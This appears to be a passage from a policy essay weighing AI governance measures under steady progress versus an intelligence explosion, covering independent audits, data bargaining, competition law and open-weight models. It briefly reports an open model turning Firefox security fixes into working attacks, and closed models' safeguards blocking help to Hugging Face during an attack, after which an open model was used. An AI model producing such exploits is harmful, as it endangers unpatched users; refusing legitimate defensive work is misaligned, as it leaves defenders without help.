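Some policies make sense whether or not an intelligence explosion occurs. One is to let independent investigators examine evidence about unreleased models and report on it without the company controlling which findings become public. This might provide the only early warning of an explosion, and it limits the power that companies gain from secrecy even if none occurs. Limits on workplace surveillance and the harvesting of personal data also protect people from misuse, whether the AI processing the data is ordinary or superhuman.

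The same is true of measures to share the gains. Brynjolfsson and Benzell note that one person's data can usually be replaced easily with another's, so individuals have little power to negotiate a price. Governments could let them bargain as a group. They could also tax dominant companies more heavily, on the grounds that some owe their position to luck. Weaker intellectual property rights in AI might help small firms too, but Brynjolfsson and Benzell cite a model in which weaker rights also reduce total output, so under steady progress governments would have to weigh one effect against the other.

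Other decisions depend heavily on how fast AI improves. A limit on monthly gains in ability would do little if the self-improvement loop were too weak to exceed it, but could be essential if the loop were strong. Under steady progress, a competition authority can spend several years on a case and still restore competition. If efficiency doubled every month, a leader's advantage could become decisive before the first hearing, so governments would need rules and powers in place beforehand.

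Releasing open-weight models is a harder decision because they limit the power of closed developers but also give dangerous abilities to anyone who can run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. Open models can also help defenders. @IT reports that when attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards stopped closed models from helping, so the company used a Chinese open model instead. Under steady progress, the benefits of competition may well outweigh the harm. In an explosion, an open model could be strong enough to cause serious damage but far too weak to limit the leader's power.

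Levine would rather encourage real competition among AI systems than slow AI down. That is sensible if the main danger is one company controlling what people know. But if an explosion is close, each additional company at the frontier is another that would have to agree to a slowdown and could start the explosion by refusing.
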